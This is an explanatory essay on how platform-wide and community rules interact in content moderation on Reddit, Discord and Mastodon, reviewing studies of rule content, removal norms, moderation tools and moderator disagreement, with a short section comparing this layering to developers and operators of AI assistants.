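# Sitewide rules and community rules in content moderation, and what they suggest for AI assistants

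## How platform rules and community rules fit together

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts and comments stay on an online platform. On Reddit, Discord and similar platforms, the company that runs the platform writes sitewide rules, which bind every user. Each community then adds community rules for its own space, and volunteer moderators interpret and enforce them. Whether a remark is allowed can therefore depend on where it is posted. Reddit, for example, is a discussion site made up of user-created forums called subreddits. Cruel jokes about a stranger's face are welcome in the subreddit r/RoastMe, but a moderator would have good reason to delete them in most other subreddits.

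Members of r/RoastMe post photos of themselves and ask for ridicule. Kasunic and Kaufman (2018), in *At Least the Pizzas You Make Are Hot*, interviewed sixteen of them and analysed more than 230,000 comments from the summer of 2017. They found that the community has firm norms of its own. People who write the insults try to take the target's perspective, and targets value scathing judgments, though some participants still worried about psychological harm. Inverse's *The strange psychology of Reddit's r/RoastMe* also describes a written rule, "don't be evil", that forbids anything implying a wish for physical harm to the person in the photo.

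Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, studied 2.8 million comments that moderators of 100 large subreddits had removed, and found that moderators across most of Reddit reject personal attacks. Some communities have more specific rules. On hci.social, a server for people who work on human-computer interaction, members may not target one another over physical appearance or body size, according to the rules reprinted in *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media* (2024).

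People move between such places without much trouble. *The Strange Case of Jekyll and Hyde* (Jung, Asati and colleagues, 2024) compared r/RoastMe with r/ToastMe, where users post photos and receive compliments. Of 265,112 users who had posted or commented at least three times, 17,337 took part in both. The study focused on the 1,356 who had both posted photos and commented in each community, and tested whether software could pick them out by writing style. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the software scored about 0.9 at telling ordinary roasters from ordinary toasters. It scored only 0.55 to 0.69 at telling the crossover users from the regulars around them, because they wrote like the regulars in both communities. In a survey of 39 crossover users, 87% said they went to r/RoastMe for the wordplay, and only four people said they went to humiliate anyone. The survey is small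 and self-reported, but the writing-style result doesn't depend on it.

### The layers on Reddit

*The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg, 2026) compares subreddits to "micro-nations" under a single sovereign, the platform. The platform's rules are set out in a user agreement and a content policy. *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance* (Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) adds Reddiquette, a code of manners that Reddit's users wrote for the whole site.

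Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report*, a 2024 filing under a California disclosure law, describes the company's Moderator Code of Conduct. Under the code, moderators must uphold the content policy and make a concerted effort to remove and report content that violates it in their communities. These unpaid volunteers therefore run their own forums by their own rules while also serving as the company's first line of enforcement there.

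Anyone can start a subreddit by giving it a name and a topic. The founder governs it with other volunteers they appoint, as *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (2025) explains. These moderators write the community rules and usually display them beside the posts. In the collection that Van Koevering and colleagues assembled, some rules read like statutes ("Do not post users' personal information") and others are informal ("don't be a dick"). Reddit doesn't require communities to have rules. When Fiesler and colleagues checked 1,000 subreddits by hand, 523 had written rules.

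Suppose someone posts the joke about a face as a comment in a gardening community. AutoModerator checks it first. Each community's moderators configure this bot themselves, mostly with lists of forbidden words, users and websites. If the joke contains a listed word, the bot can remove it and reply with the reason, or flag it for human review. If nothing matches, the comment appears. Other members can vote it down, which makes it less prominent, or report it. A moderator who sees it decides whether it breaks the community's rules, and can remove it and ban its author from the community.

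Reddit's administrators, who are paid employees, enforce the sitewide rules. They can remove content in any community. They can also penalize a user's account, which may get a warning, then a three-day suspension, then a seven-day suspension, then a permanent ban. If a community repeatedly breaks sitewide rules, administrators can act against the whole community. Reddit lists warnings, a "not safe for work" tag, quarantine (which puts the community behind a warning screen and makes it harder to find) and a ban.

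Volunteers do most of the labour of moderation. According to *Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms as a Countermeasure against Deepfakes* (2025), roughly 60,000 volunteers moderate more than 100,000 active communities, against about 400 paid administrators. In the first half of 2024 users produced 5.33 billion pieces of content, and moderators and administrators removed 3.1% of it, or about 165 million items. Volunteers accounted for half of those removals, and automated tools such as AutoModerator carried out 71% of the volunteers' actions. If that share holds for removals, volunteers removed about 24 million items by their own judgement in six months, or about 400 each. Automated tools therefore do much of the work of enforcing a community's own standards, using word lists that volunteers wrote earlier.

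### What a community may decide for itself

According to Right To Be's *Reddit Safety Guide*, subreddits may make their own rules and enforce them as they see fit, as long as these do not violate Reddit's. A post must therefore follow both the sitewide rules and the community's. Moderators can add as many restrictions as they like, such as bans on memes, politics or posts without a photo. They can also allow what nearly every other community forbids, as the moderators of r/RoastMe do with insults. But they can't permit anything the sitewide rules forbid, and moderators who let such posts through put the whole community at risk.

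The boundary of S is less sharp than the notation suggests, because somebody has to interpret it. Reddit announced an anti-harassment policy in May 2015, and r/RoastMe, a forum for insulting strangers, opened that August. The natural reading is that the policy permits the forum because mockery isn't harassment when the target has asked for it in a place set aside for it. The same words sent to the same person unasked in another subreddit might well be harassment. r/RoastMe therefore needs no exemption from the sitewide rule. The setting changes whether the rule applies, so whoever applies it has to know the setting.

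Reddit's choices can also change the rules that communities write. Van Koevering and colleagues tracked the rule pages of 2,281 subreddits from 2011 to 2023 and found that intervention by the company does not always lead communities to add rules. When Reddit handles a problem itself, communities may copy fewer new rules from one another.

### Rules and norms

A norm is a shared expectation about acceptable behaviour, whether or not it is written down. For Chandrasekharan and colleagues, a rule is a norm that someone has formalized in writing, and moderators sometimes create one from an expectation they have long enforced behind the scenes. However, most of the norms these researchers extracted from removed comments matched no written rule in the communities concerned.

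Some community norms would surprise a newcomer. Moderators in certain groups of subreddits remove comments that only say thanks. In specialist forums such as r/AskScience, they remove comments that explain a new discovery with high-school science. Members learn these norms by seeing which comments survive, watching the votes and replies, and sometimes having a comment removed. Other norms come from outside the community. On most of the internet, people read a message in capital letters as shouting, so no subreddit has to explain that.

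Muralidharan, Ahn and Truong (2026) point out in *Federating Governance*, their study of rules on Mastodon, that moderators use discretion and that what they enforce can drift from what they have written. Reading a community's rules therefore shows only part of how it works, and nearly half of the communities in the Fiesler sample had no written rules.

### Discord

Discord is a chat platform whose communities are called servers, each with its own channels, owner and members, an arrangement close to Reddit's. Discord's *Community Guidelines* (2025), in force since 29 September 2025, contain 27 numbered rules that apply to all content, behaviour, servers and apps on the platform. The rules cover harassment, threats, hate speech, spam and scams, among other things. If someone breaks a rule, the company can issue a warning, remove content, suspend an account, or permanently remove an account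 or an entire server.

Below that, server owners and volunteer moderators set norms that "can go beyond" the company's guidelines, according to Discord's *How We Enforce Rules*. This fits the account above, in which a server can add to C but cannot change S. Discord gives moderators a filter called AutoMod, much as Reddit provides AutoModerator.

Discord leaves even very small matters to server owners. Its *Developing Server Rules* discusses "hoisting", which means starting a display name with exclamation marks so that it rises to the top of the list of members online. Discord suggests a rule against hoisting but says that owners who don't mind it can leave the rule out.

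A sitewide rule can also set the conditions under which a community may allow something, as Discord's does for sexually explicit material. Discord bars this material for anyone under 18, and server owners must put an age-restricted label on channels that contain it. Adults may share it in a labelled channel, subject to the company's other rules, but an owner may still ban it from the server altogether. Discord also reserves the right to act against content that violates the spirit of its guidelines when a new kind of harm appears that the current text doesn't cover.

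### Mastodon, where no company sets rules for everyone

Mastodon is free software for running a social network. Thousands of people and organisations run their own Mastodon servers, which exchange posts so that a user on one can follow a user on another. This is called federation. Each server has its own rules and moderators. There are no sitewide rules, so S is empty in the notation used for Reddit, although each server still has to obey the law where it operates.

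Mastodon administrators therefore have power only over their own servers. According to Mastodon's documentation, last updated in January 2026, an administrator can't moderate a user on another server, only the copy of that user's posts on the administrator's own server. If somebody opened a Mastodon server for roasting, the people who run hci.social could not close it or make it change its rules, but they could restrict its contact with their server to varying degrees. They could reject its images and other files, or limit it, which hides its accounts from public view on hci.social except to existing followers. They could also suspend it, which removes every follow between the two servers, and those follows don't come back if the suspension is lifted. Administrators also share blocklists of servers that others have judged to be a problem, so one server's decision can spread to many.

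Something like a common standard exists, but it is voluntary. Mastodon (2019) introduced a Server Covenant that applies only to servers the project promotes on its own website. In the current text, their operators commit to actively moderating against racism, sexism, homophobia and transphobia, making daily backups, giving a second person emergency access, and announcing a shutdown three months ahead. A server that ignores these commitments loses its place in the list that newcomers see but stays on the network.

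Muralidharan and colleagues describe federation as a bargain in which servers accept a few basic norms, such as a ban on hate speech, in exchange for staying connected. That seems to describe how many administrators behave, but the software doesn't enforce it. If a server breaks the bargain, each of the other servers decides how to respond. The organisation behind Mastodon is in the same position as everyone else when it moderates its own servers. Its moderators may disconnect from a server that shows a pattern of harmful behaviour, as Mastodon's *Moderation Decisions and Appeals* explains, but they cannot shut that server down.

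### The same question for AI assistants

An AI assistant also answers to several parties at once. The developer is the company that trains the model and writes the developer specification, a document that sets out how the model should behave everywhere. The operator is the business, community or person that deploys the assistant and gives it standing instructions in a system prompt, which the model reads before a conversation starts. The user is whoever talks to it. The developer's position resembles Reddit's, and the operator's resembles that of a subreddit's moderators. If a comedy club and a primary school deploy the same model, the joke about a face again raises the question of whether the assistant should apply the same rules in both places or follow the norms of the group it is serving. To follow those norms, it would need what an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute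 calls normative competence, the ability to detect what a group sanctions, work out which behaviour caused the sanction, and adjust.

### How researchers score a moderation tool

Whether software can apply a community's standards is partly an empirical question. Researchers usually test it by comparing the software's decisions with those of human moderators, and they commonly use four scores. Suppose a community receives 1,000 comments, and its moderators remove 100 and keep 900. A tool flags 80 comments for removal, of which the moderators had removed 60 and kept 20.

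- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that match the moderators'. The tool agrees on 60 removed comments and 880 kept ones, so its accuracy is 940 out of 1,000, or 94%.
- Precision is the share of flagged comments that the moderators really removed: 60 out of 80, or 75%.
- Recall is the share of removed comments that the tool caught: 60 out of 100, or 60%.
- F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here it is about 0.67, and it falls sharply if either part is poor.

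Accuracy is the easiest of these measures to misread. A tool that never flags anything would match the moderators' decisions on all 900 kept comments and score 90%, with a recall of zero. Because the sample has so few removals, this no-violation baseline is only four points below the score of the tool that caught 60 of them. The same problem occurs in milder form in real studies. Fiesler and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from a subreddit's description whether it had a rule about publishing personal information. Its accuracy was 0.85, but its precision was 0.60, so roughly four in ten of its positive answers were wrong.

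All four scores are also calculated as if the moderators' decisions were correct, but moderators miss many violations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimates that in the 97 most popular communities on Reddit, moderators removed about one in twenty of the comments that broke eight widely accepted norms in 2016, and about one in ten in 2020. A comment may have stayed up because it was acceptable or because no moderator read it. In the worked example, some of the 20 comments that count against the tool's precision could therefore be violations that the moderators overlooked.

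## What communities write in their rules

Busy communities nearly always have written rules, while quiet ones often have none. Fiesler and colleagues read 1,000 subreddits by hand, drawn from the 10,000 most popular in November 2016, and found that just over half had rules. In April 2017 they ran a classifier on 100,000 subreddits, a set that reached much further down the popularity ranking, and it detected rules in 23,752, or about a quarter. *AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2025) examined Reddit's own rules field for 227,737 English-language subreddits. In November 2024, 32% of these subreddits had rules, compared with 96% of the largest 1%.

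Whether a subreddit has rules also varies with its subject. In the hand-read sample, 79% of writing subreddits had rules, compared with 6% of personal subreddits, which are mostly small groups of friends.

### What the rules are about

Fiesler and colleagues read 300 of the rules and drew up a list of 24 types, which can overlap. They then labelled all 3,789 rules from the 523 subreddits by hand. A subreddit with rules had seven on average, and 72% of the rules dealt with what people may post or how they may behave. Of the subreddits with rules, 39% had one about staying on topic, 24% had one about harassment and 20% had one about hate speech.

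The researchers also separated restrictive rules, which tell members what not to do, from prescriptive rules, which tell them what to do. Of the hand-labelled rules, 47% were restrictive and 39% prescriptive, and most subreddits had both. Rules on spam, harassment and hate speech were usually prohibitions. Rules on formatting and manners were more often instructions, so "be civil" was more common than "don't be a dick". In the larger set, the classifiers found both kinds in more than 99% of subreddits with rules, but the classifier for prescriptive rules had an F1 of only 0.50, so the hand-labelled figures are more reliable.

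In *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) tracked subreddit rules over time. From archived copies of subreddit front pages, they recovered 67,545 different rules that 5,225 communities displayed between April 2018 and December 2023. These communities produced about two-thirds of activity on Reddit. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to sort the rules by tone, target and topic, giving it six similar examples with each rule. They checked its labels against their own on 200 rules. Agreement was 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people labelling the same rules separately reached 0.83.

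The two studies used different samples and slightly different definitions, but several of their categories are close enough to compare. For each category, the table gives the percentage of communities with at least one rule of that kind, counting only communities that have rules.

| Kind of rule | Fiesler and colleagues, 2016 | Leibmann and colleagues, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive | 85% | 88% |
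| Prescriptive | 88% | 72% |
| Format of posts | 45% | 44% |
| Links and outside content | 37% | 36% |
| Images | 30% | 26% |
| Advertising and selling | 26% | 43% |

The most common topics in the later study were spam and low-quality posts, covered by rules in 75% of communities, and respect for other people, covered in 72%. *Shaping Online Dialogue* (Fang, Yang and Zhu, 2023) found much the same in 799 rules from 100 popular subreddits. Respect for others was required by 87 of the subreddits, and 79 required posts to be on topic.

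Other rules depend more on what a community is for. Only 21% of the communities in the Leibmann data had rules that treat some users differently from others, for example by barring new accounts. Such rules were 1.36 times as common in discussion communities and in those for particular identity groups. News communities were 1.58 times as likely as others to regulate links. Among the art subreddits whose rules Fiesler and colleagues read, 56% had one about copyright. Some rules are specific to a single community, such as r/otterable's requirement that every post contain otters.

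Categories like these can make communities look more alike than they are. Fang and colleagues put "No hate speech" from r/gifs and "Be nice" from r/tipofmyjoystick under the same heading, although many rude remarks would break only the second. Comparing exact wording makes communities look less alike than they are. Fiesler and colleagues found that only 3% of the hand-labelled rules appeared word for word in more than one subreddit, but moderators can make the same demand in different words. The real overlap in what communities ask of their members must lie between these measures.

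A missing rule is also hard to interpret. Only 16% of the hand-read subreddits with rules had one about publishing personal information, but Reddit's content policy forbids it everywhere on the site. Of the 100,000 subreddits in the larger set, just 164 mentioned the content policy or terms of service in their descriptions, while 3,674 mentioned Reddiquette.

### Whether the wording matters

Researchers disagree about whether the difference between restrictive and prescriptive rules is worth recording. Fang and colleagues object that "be civil" and "don't be mean" ask for the same behaviour. Muralidharan and colleagues dropped the distinction from their study of Mastodon because the people labelling rules kept confusing the two. However, Leibmann and colleagues found that members speak better of their moderators in communities with prescriptive rules and worse of them in communities with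 restrictive rules.

To reach this result, the researchers collected 3.8 million posts and comments in which members discussed how their community was run. A language model labelled each one positive, neutral or negative. In the average community, 11% were positive and 32% negative. The researchers then compared communities with a given kind of rule to those without it.

News communities, for instance, are more likely to have rules about links and may also have unhappier members, so simply comparing communities with and without such rules would have been misleading. The researchers therefore weighted each community by one divided by the probability that a community of its size and topic would be in its group. Suppose that 80 of 100 large news communities have a rule about links. Each of those 80 counts 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times, and each of the other 20 counts 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 times, so large news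 communities have a total weight of 100 in each group.

After this adjustment, rules about formatting, tags, commercial activity, and voting, commenting or reporting were associated with better opinions of moderators. In communities with rules about who may participate, the share of positive posts was 1.83 percentage points higher, about a sixth more than the average community's 11%. Rules that mentioned bans were associated with worse opinions, as were rules against brigading, in which a group descends on a community to disrupt it or swing its votes.

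Rewriting their rules might not make moderators more popular. A community that is often raided is likely to write a rule against raids, and its members may be unhappy because of the raids, not the rule. The weighting corrects for size and topic but not for problems like raids.

### What happens after a community adds a rule

Communities change their rules fairly slowly. In the Leibmann data, a set of rules stayed the same for 378 days on average. The researchers found 6,645 cases where a community added a rule and the archive dated the change to within a week. For each one, they compared members' discussion of moderation in the year before with their discussion in six two-month periods afterwards.

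Opinion improved at first. The share of positive posts rose by 0.61 percentage points and the share of negative posts fell by 0.77. After about six months, neither share differed significantly from its level in the year before the change.

Leibmann and colleagues speculate that a new rule improves opinion partly because it shows members that the moderators are responding to them, and that this signal weakens with time. This is plausible, since members would presumably come to take the rule for granted, but the study didn't test it. The study also had no comparison group of communities that added no rules, so something else could explain the improvement. For example, new moderators might write a rule during a few months of goodwill that had little to do with it. There were too few additions to tell whether some kinds of rule have a more lasting effect.

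### Why communities have similar rules

Two communities may have the same rule because they faced the same problem or because one copied the other. *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* draws on interviews from the summer of 2022 with 40 people who ran communities. Nine ran subreddits, 14 ran fan encyclopedias on Fandom, and 17 ran servers in the Fediverse, the network that includes Mastodon. The researchers chose communities whose rules resembled those of others.

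Few of these leaders had rules in mind when their community began, and most looked for a template elsewhere. Administrators on the Fediverse copied the most, and some took another server's entire list and never changed it. Several used the rules of mastodon.social, a very large server run by Mastodon's creator. They wanted rules that would deal with abuse and make them look responsible to other administrators, who can cut off a server they distrust.

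Leaders on Reddit and Fandom talked more about using rules to set their community apart, and didn't describe copying rules purely for reputation. When newcomers to a subreddit for IT professionals kept asking for help with their computers, a moderator added a rule that posts must be relevant to the profession and created a separate subreddit for troubleshooting. The researchers suggest that subreddits have less need to prove themselves to one another because they already share Reddit's sitewide rules and can't cut each other off.

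Interviews like these can show that communities copy rules for reputation, but not how often. Van Koevering and colleagues looked for signs of copying in their archive of subreddit rules by estimating, for pairs of subreddits in each month, how likely one was to adopt a rule the other already had. Adoption was generally more likely when the two covered similar topics. Sharing a moderator also made it more likely for some rules, such as those against off-topic posts, which are easy to carry from one community to another. Sharing users never made adoption significantly more likely, and made it less likely for several kinds of rule.

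However, the most consistent predictor was a community's size. Larger communities adopted more rules of every kind, regardless of their connections to other communities. This supports the view that moderators add rules to deal with problems caused by growth, while contact with other communities influences which rules they choose.

If many servers forbid hate speech in words copied from mastodon.social, their agreement is weaker evidence of a shared moral view than if each had reached that rule independently. Still, the administrators chose which list to copy and could have removed any rule they disliked.

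### How rules grow with a community

Muralidharan and colleagues collected 28,910 rules from 6,660 Mastodon servers in August 2024. The servers had from one to more than two million users, and the researchers left out mastodon.social as unusual. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to sort the rules into 19 topics, and its labels matched human labels 76% of the time. Hate speech, harassment and illegal content were the main topics on servers of every size, which the researchers call a "shared normative floor".

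A typical server had 34% more rules than a server a tenth of its size, with 53% more words in them and 23% more topics. Its rules were also harder to read, by about eight points on a 100-point scale. A server with ten times as many connections to other servers had only 9% more rules. Busier communities on Reddit also had more rules. Leibmann and colleagues counted an average of 4.3 rules in communities with fewer than ten posts and comments a day, and 9.3 in those with more than 10,000.

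The Mastodon figures come from a single point in time, so they don't show whether servers add rules as they grow. The researchers also recovered older versions of the rules for 60 servers. Only 19% of these servers had changed their rules between October 2022 and January 2023, when many people were arriving from Twitter. The Fediverse administrators interviewed for *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* also said that they rarely changed theirs. Perhaps people who expect to run a large server write more rules at the start.

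According to Van Koevering and colleagues, between 37% and 51% of the subreddits that entered their archive each year from 2011 to 2013 began with very few rules. Later subreddits increasingly started with a ready-made set. Existing communities also tended to move towards heavier regulation, with 1,160 moves towards it and 796 towards lighter regulation. The researchers call this trend irreversible, which seems too strong when two in five moves went the other way. Moderators may consider loosening rules when activity declines. After a television series ended and its subreddit became less active, the moderators debated whether to start allowing memes and fan fiction.

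### Rules about AI-generated content

Thousands of communities had to decide how to handle generative AI at about the same time, and Reddit left the decision to them. Lloyd and colleagues visited the same 227,737 subreddits in July 2023 and November 2024. The number with a rule about AI rose from 1,348 to 2,808, or from 0.6% to 1.2%. Among the largest 1% of subreddits, the share rose from 8.4% to 17.1%. The share of subreddits with any rules rose proportionally much less, from 29% to 32%.

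The researchers also examined 4,458 AI rules from the second visit, using GPT-4o to label them. Some rules received more than one label.

- 55% banned AI content outright.
- 24% banned it with exceptions.
- 18% required people to disclose it.
- 19% allowed it in some form.
- 1% required it.

One food community accepts AI-written salsa recipes if the poster makes the salsa and includes a real photo. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) reports that r/aianimeart requires every submission to be AI-generated and that r/aiArt forbids members to question whether an image was made with AI.

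More than half of the AI rules concerned images or art. Art and celebrity communities made up nearly a third of the subreddits with AI rules, but only 6% of the subreddits whose rules didn't mention AI. The most common reason given for a rule was that AI content was low-quality, inauthentic or lazy. Ethical objections appeared in only 3% of rules. The count ends in November 2024, so it doesn't cover how communities have responded to the stronger models released since.

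Subreddits for emotional and social support were less likely than others to have an AI rule. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that moderators often write a rule after a dispute, and that members of a support group may agree about AI so widely that no dispute has arisen. A community with no rule on a subject may therefore still hold a strong norm about it.

### What moderators do with the rules

Rule pages contain little about enforcement. In the hand-read sample, only 21% of rules mentioned how moderators enforce them or what happens to people who break them, and 44% of the subreddits with rules gave no such information anywhere. Leibmann and colleagues recorded which rules communities posted, but not how often moderators applied them. Measuring that requires records of removed comments. Researchers can also use these records to separate macro norms, which moderators enforce across most of a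 platform, from meso norms, which they enforce in smaller groups of communities, and micro norms, which they enforce in single communities.

Some rules may be almost impossible to enforce. People can't reliably tell AI-generated content from human work, as Lloyd and colleagues note, so a moderator may miss many violations of a ban on AI content. The ban could still have some effect, because members can learn from it what the community expects.

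Moderators also seem to find enforcement harder to settle than the standards themselves. Van Koevering and colleagues divided the number of monthly changes to each type of rule by the number of such rules they observed. The ratio was 1.08 for rules about enforcement, the highest of any type, and about 0.70 for rules on harassment and off-topic posts. Some of the measured changes may be noise, because the model that sorted the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the majority view of three human labellers only 67% of the time.

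Moderators can also change how they apply rules before they change the text. One subreddit moderator interviewed for *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* said the team sometimes found that its rules no longer matched its decisions, and then rewrote them "based off of how we actually have been applying them".

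## What moderators remove and where they disagree

A moderator's removal of a comment is evidence of a standard, even if no one has written that standard down. Chandrasekharan and colleagues used removals to work out what moderators across Reddit enforce. From May 2016 to March 2017, they saved public comments as people posted them and checked each one 24 hours later. If a moderator had removed a comment, Reddit showed "[removed]" in place of the text, and the researchers looked up the original in their own copy.

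This gave them 4.6 million removed comments. They discarded AutoModerator's notices and about a million replies to other removed comments, because moderators often delete all the replies under a comment they remove. They also left out non-English communities and those with fewer than 5,000 removals. The remaining 2.8 million comments came from 100 subreddits.

### Macro, meso and micro norms

The researchers couldn't observe how one community's moderators would treat a comment posted in another, so they estimated it. For each subreddit, they trained a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, on comments the subreddit's moderators had removed and an equal number they had left up. The classifiers had an average F1 of 0.71. A program that flagged every comment in such a sample would have an F1 of 0.67, from a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

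They then ran all 100 classifiers on all 2.8 million comments to predict whether each subreddit's moderators would have removed each comment if it had been posted there. They grouped subreddits whose classifiers tended to flag the same comments. Six of the ten resulting groups had between 3 and 43 subreddits, and the other four had only one each.

For macro norms, the researchers took the comments that at least 96 of the 100 classifiers flagged. For the other two levels, they looked for comments that classifiers inside a group flagged but most classifiers outside it didn't. Software sorted the comments at each level into topics. Three people then read ten comments from each topic and named the norm that the comments broke.

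| Level | Norms found | Examples of what moderators remove |
|---|---|---|
| Macro (most of the 100 subreddits) | 8 | Personal attacks; racist or homophobic hate speech; misogynistic slurs; links to pornography; abuse or criticism of moderators |
| Meso (a group of subreddits) | 21 | Jokes and sarcasm in a group that includes r/science and r/AskHistorians; links to illegal live streams in a group made up mostly of gaming subreddits; hostility towards Muslims and immigrants in r/videos, r/gifs and r/OldSchoolCool |
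| Micro (one subreddit) | 15 | Diet advice in r/askscience; guesses about other people's motives in r/BlackPeopleTwitter; Wikipedia links offered as a source in r/AskReddit, which had no written rule against them |

Nearly every classifier flagged openly racist comments, so those comments counted towards a macro norm. The meso level included remarks that most classifiers did not flag, such as a complaint that a country was importing "rubbish" from other countries. The other 97 subreddits therefore don't necessarily tolerate hostility towards Muslims. Communities may differ mainly in how mild a hostile remark must be before moderators leave it alone.

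Macro norms aren't always shared moral views. Moderators nearly everywhere remove comments that abuse or criticize them, but that doesn't show that members want those comments removed.

The method also assumes, among other things, that a classifier can stand in for moderators on material they rarely see. The r/askscience classifier had to classify offers to trade Pokémon, though it had probably learned little about them. Nobody posted the comment in all 96 communities, so agreement among the 96 classifiers shows only that their predictions match.

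Another assumption is that the comments left up were acceptable. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* estimates that about 6% of comments in large subreddits in 2016 broke widely accepted norms, and most of them stayed up. These are probably too few to badly distort the classifiers' results, but they show that a behaviour can break a macro norm and still be common.

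Some norms don't appear in the data because nobody breaks them. A community might object strongly to television spoilers, but its classifier can't learn this if no one has posted any. The researchers also couldn't separate AutoModerator's removals from human ones, and they didn't have the surrounding conversations. The three readers failed to identify a norm in 32 of the 100 topics. Even so, the classifiers were useful enough to become part of Crossmod, a later moderation tool.

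Votes can reveal norms that moderators never enforce. *ValueScope* (Park, Li et al., 2024) studied 13 subreddits by using a language model to rewrite comments, changing only one trait at a time, such as politeness or humour. A second model, trained on the community's votes, predicted how each change would affect the comment's score. In r/askscience, serious and supportive comments did best. Its parody, r/shittyaskscience, had a weaker preference for supportive comments, although every community preferred them to toxic ones. The voting model picked the higher-scoring of two real comments about 74% of the time, so small differences between communities may not mean much.

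### Unwritten criteria for removal

Two communities can both forbid personal attacks and still disagree about what counts as one. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) reexamined the 2016–17 removals for such differences. They trained a separate model for each subreddit to judge fragments of text. During training, the software split each comment into two parts at random, scored each one separately, and combined the scores to predict whether moderators had removed the comment.

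After training, each subreddit's model could score a single word or short phrase from 0 to 1, estimating how likely moderators were to remove a comment containing it. The researchers could compare communities directly by scoring the same phrases with every model.

The scores help predict removals. When the models scored whole comments in two parts, their F1 was 0.80, almost the same as the 0.81 of a standard classifier that processed each comment in one piece. Using only the average score of a comment's three-word fragments, the models ranked a removed comment above a kept one about 83% of the time. Community differences mattered too, since a standard classifier trained on many subreddits together, without data on which subreddit each comment came from, had an F1 of only 0.73.

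Some differences are about tone. "Holy shit" scored 0.84 in r/history but 0.51 in r/politics. Others depend on what a community argues about. "Russian" scored 0.96 in r/politics, against an average of 0.56, because users there accused one another of being Russian spies.

In r/Games, place names such as "San Francisco" and "Utah" had unusually high scores. The researchers interpret this as strict enforcement of the rule against off-topic comments, a rule common to many subreddits. The names of some games and companies also scored highly. The researchers read the comments behind these scores and found that moderators had often removed criticism of game companies. A newcomer would be unlikely to predict this from a rule about civility or low-quality comments.

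Tolerance for rudeness also varied. The researchers grouped phrases that had similar patterns of scores across subreddits, and considered nine of the groups personal attacks. Direct insults to someone's intelligence averaged 0.84, while a group they called "boundary-crossing advice" averaged 0.57. One subreddit scored much lower on the advice group than on the other groups, perhaps because its members come for advice. However, the grouping was statistically weak, and the advice group contains phrases as harmless as "find your", so calling all nine groups personal attacks is a stretch.

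Comments about moderators are a good test of whether such a model has learned a sensible standard. Kim and colleagues generated 50 comments that mentioned a "mod" without criticizing anyone. Of 60 subreddit models, 16 flagged all 50. In the underlying data, moderators in 16% of subreddits had removed more than 90% of comments containing the word.

That figure overstates how harsh moderators are, because the researchers built their data so that half of all comments were removals. They estimate that moderators remove only about 5% of comments on Reddit. If nine in ten comments mentioning "mod" are removals in a balanced sample, about a third would be removals on the real site. That is still more than six times the usual rate, but moderators leave most such comments up.

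Kim and colleagues warn that the models may have learned accidental patterns instead of what moderators intended. The dates of the data add to this risk because the removed comments span ten months, while the kept comments came only from October and November 2016, around a US presidential election. A model could therefore associate a phrase with removal just because it was common at other times of year.

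### How often moderators disagree

Both of these methods treat a community's moderators as if they had a single view. Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* by asking four of that subreddit's 19 moderators to judge old comments again. Members of r/ChangeMyView post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, under rules that forbid rudeness and accusations of bad faith. Two moderators judged each of 134 comments, and they disagreed on 14%. In 26% of cases, their judgements differed from what had originally happened to the comment.

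The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, such as comments that users had reported and moderators had kept, so disagreement on ordinary comments is probably lower. But r/ChangeMyView also has detailed rules, and its moderators had already worked to make enforcement clear, which may have reduced disagreement. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Venire*, found only one other audit of this kind, a 2019 study by Lucas and colleagues, in which moderators of another large subreddit disagreed on 23% of comments.

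Moderators may not notice these disagreements. Most of the eight moderators interviewed for *Venire* thought disputes were rare in their communities. One, from r/ChangeMyView, pointed out that moderators seldom know about each other's decisions.

Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, looked for disputes in the moderation records of 24 subreddits that had invited a bot to publish their logs. The logs cover five years, ending with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and contain 4.3 million approvals and removals by 783 people and 67 bots. Most of these communities are political or controversial, such as r/conspiracy, r/socialism and r/moderatepolitics, so they may attract more borderline comments than a gardening forum would. Moderators who volunteer to publish their logs may also behave differently from those who don't.

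The researchers called a case disputed if at least two moderators, including bots, took opposite actions on the same comment. Disputed cases accounted for 13.54% of all actions. The paper describes this as one case in seven, but each disputed case involves at least two actions, so the 578,251 actions in disputed cases cover at most about 8% of the 3.7 million comments. The logs record a dispute only when someone reverses a decision, so a comment counts as undisputed if nobody looked at it a second time, or if a colleague disagreed but let the decision stand.

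In 87% of disputes, a bot acted first and a person acted last, usually to restore a comment the bot had removed. For example, AutoModerator removed a comment by someone who jokingly called themselves a "europoor", because the word was on a list meant to catch racism. In another case, it found "tren", a string from a ban on transgender topics, inside "entrenched".

These reversals show that crude word filters create work for moderators, but not how often the filters are wrong, because bot removals that nobody reversed are in the undisputed group. Some communities also set AutoModerator to hold suspicious comments until a person can check them, so restoring one doesn't necessarily mean that anyone disagreed about the rules.

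It is also unclear how many disputes were between people. Alipour and colleagues report that 54% of the actions in disputed cases were in cases without a bot, but that only 8% of disputes began and ended with a human moderator. The paper doesn't explain this difference, and both figures could be true only if disputes among people involved many more actions each than other disputes did.

When one moderator reversed another's action, the one who reversed it had served 51 days longer on average, across 11,587 pairs of actions. The researchers interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues, but newer moderators may also hesitate to overrule senior ones. The gap is also small for teams whose members may serve for years.

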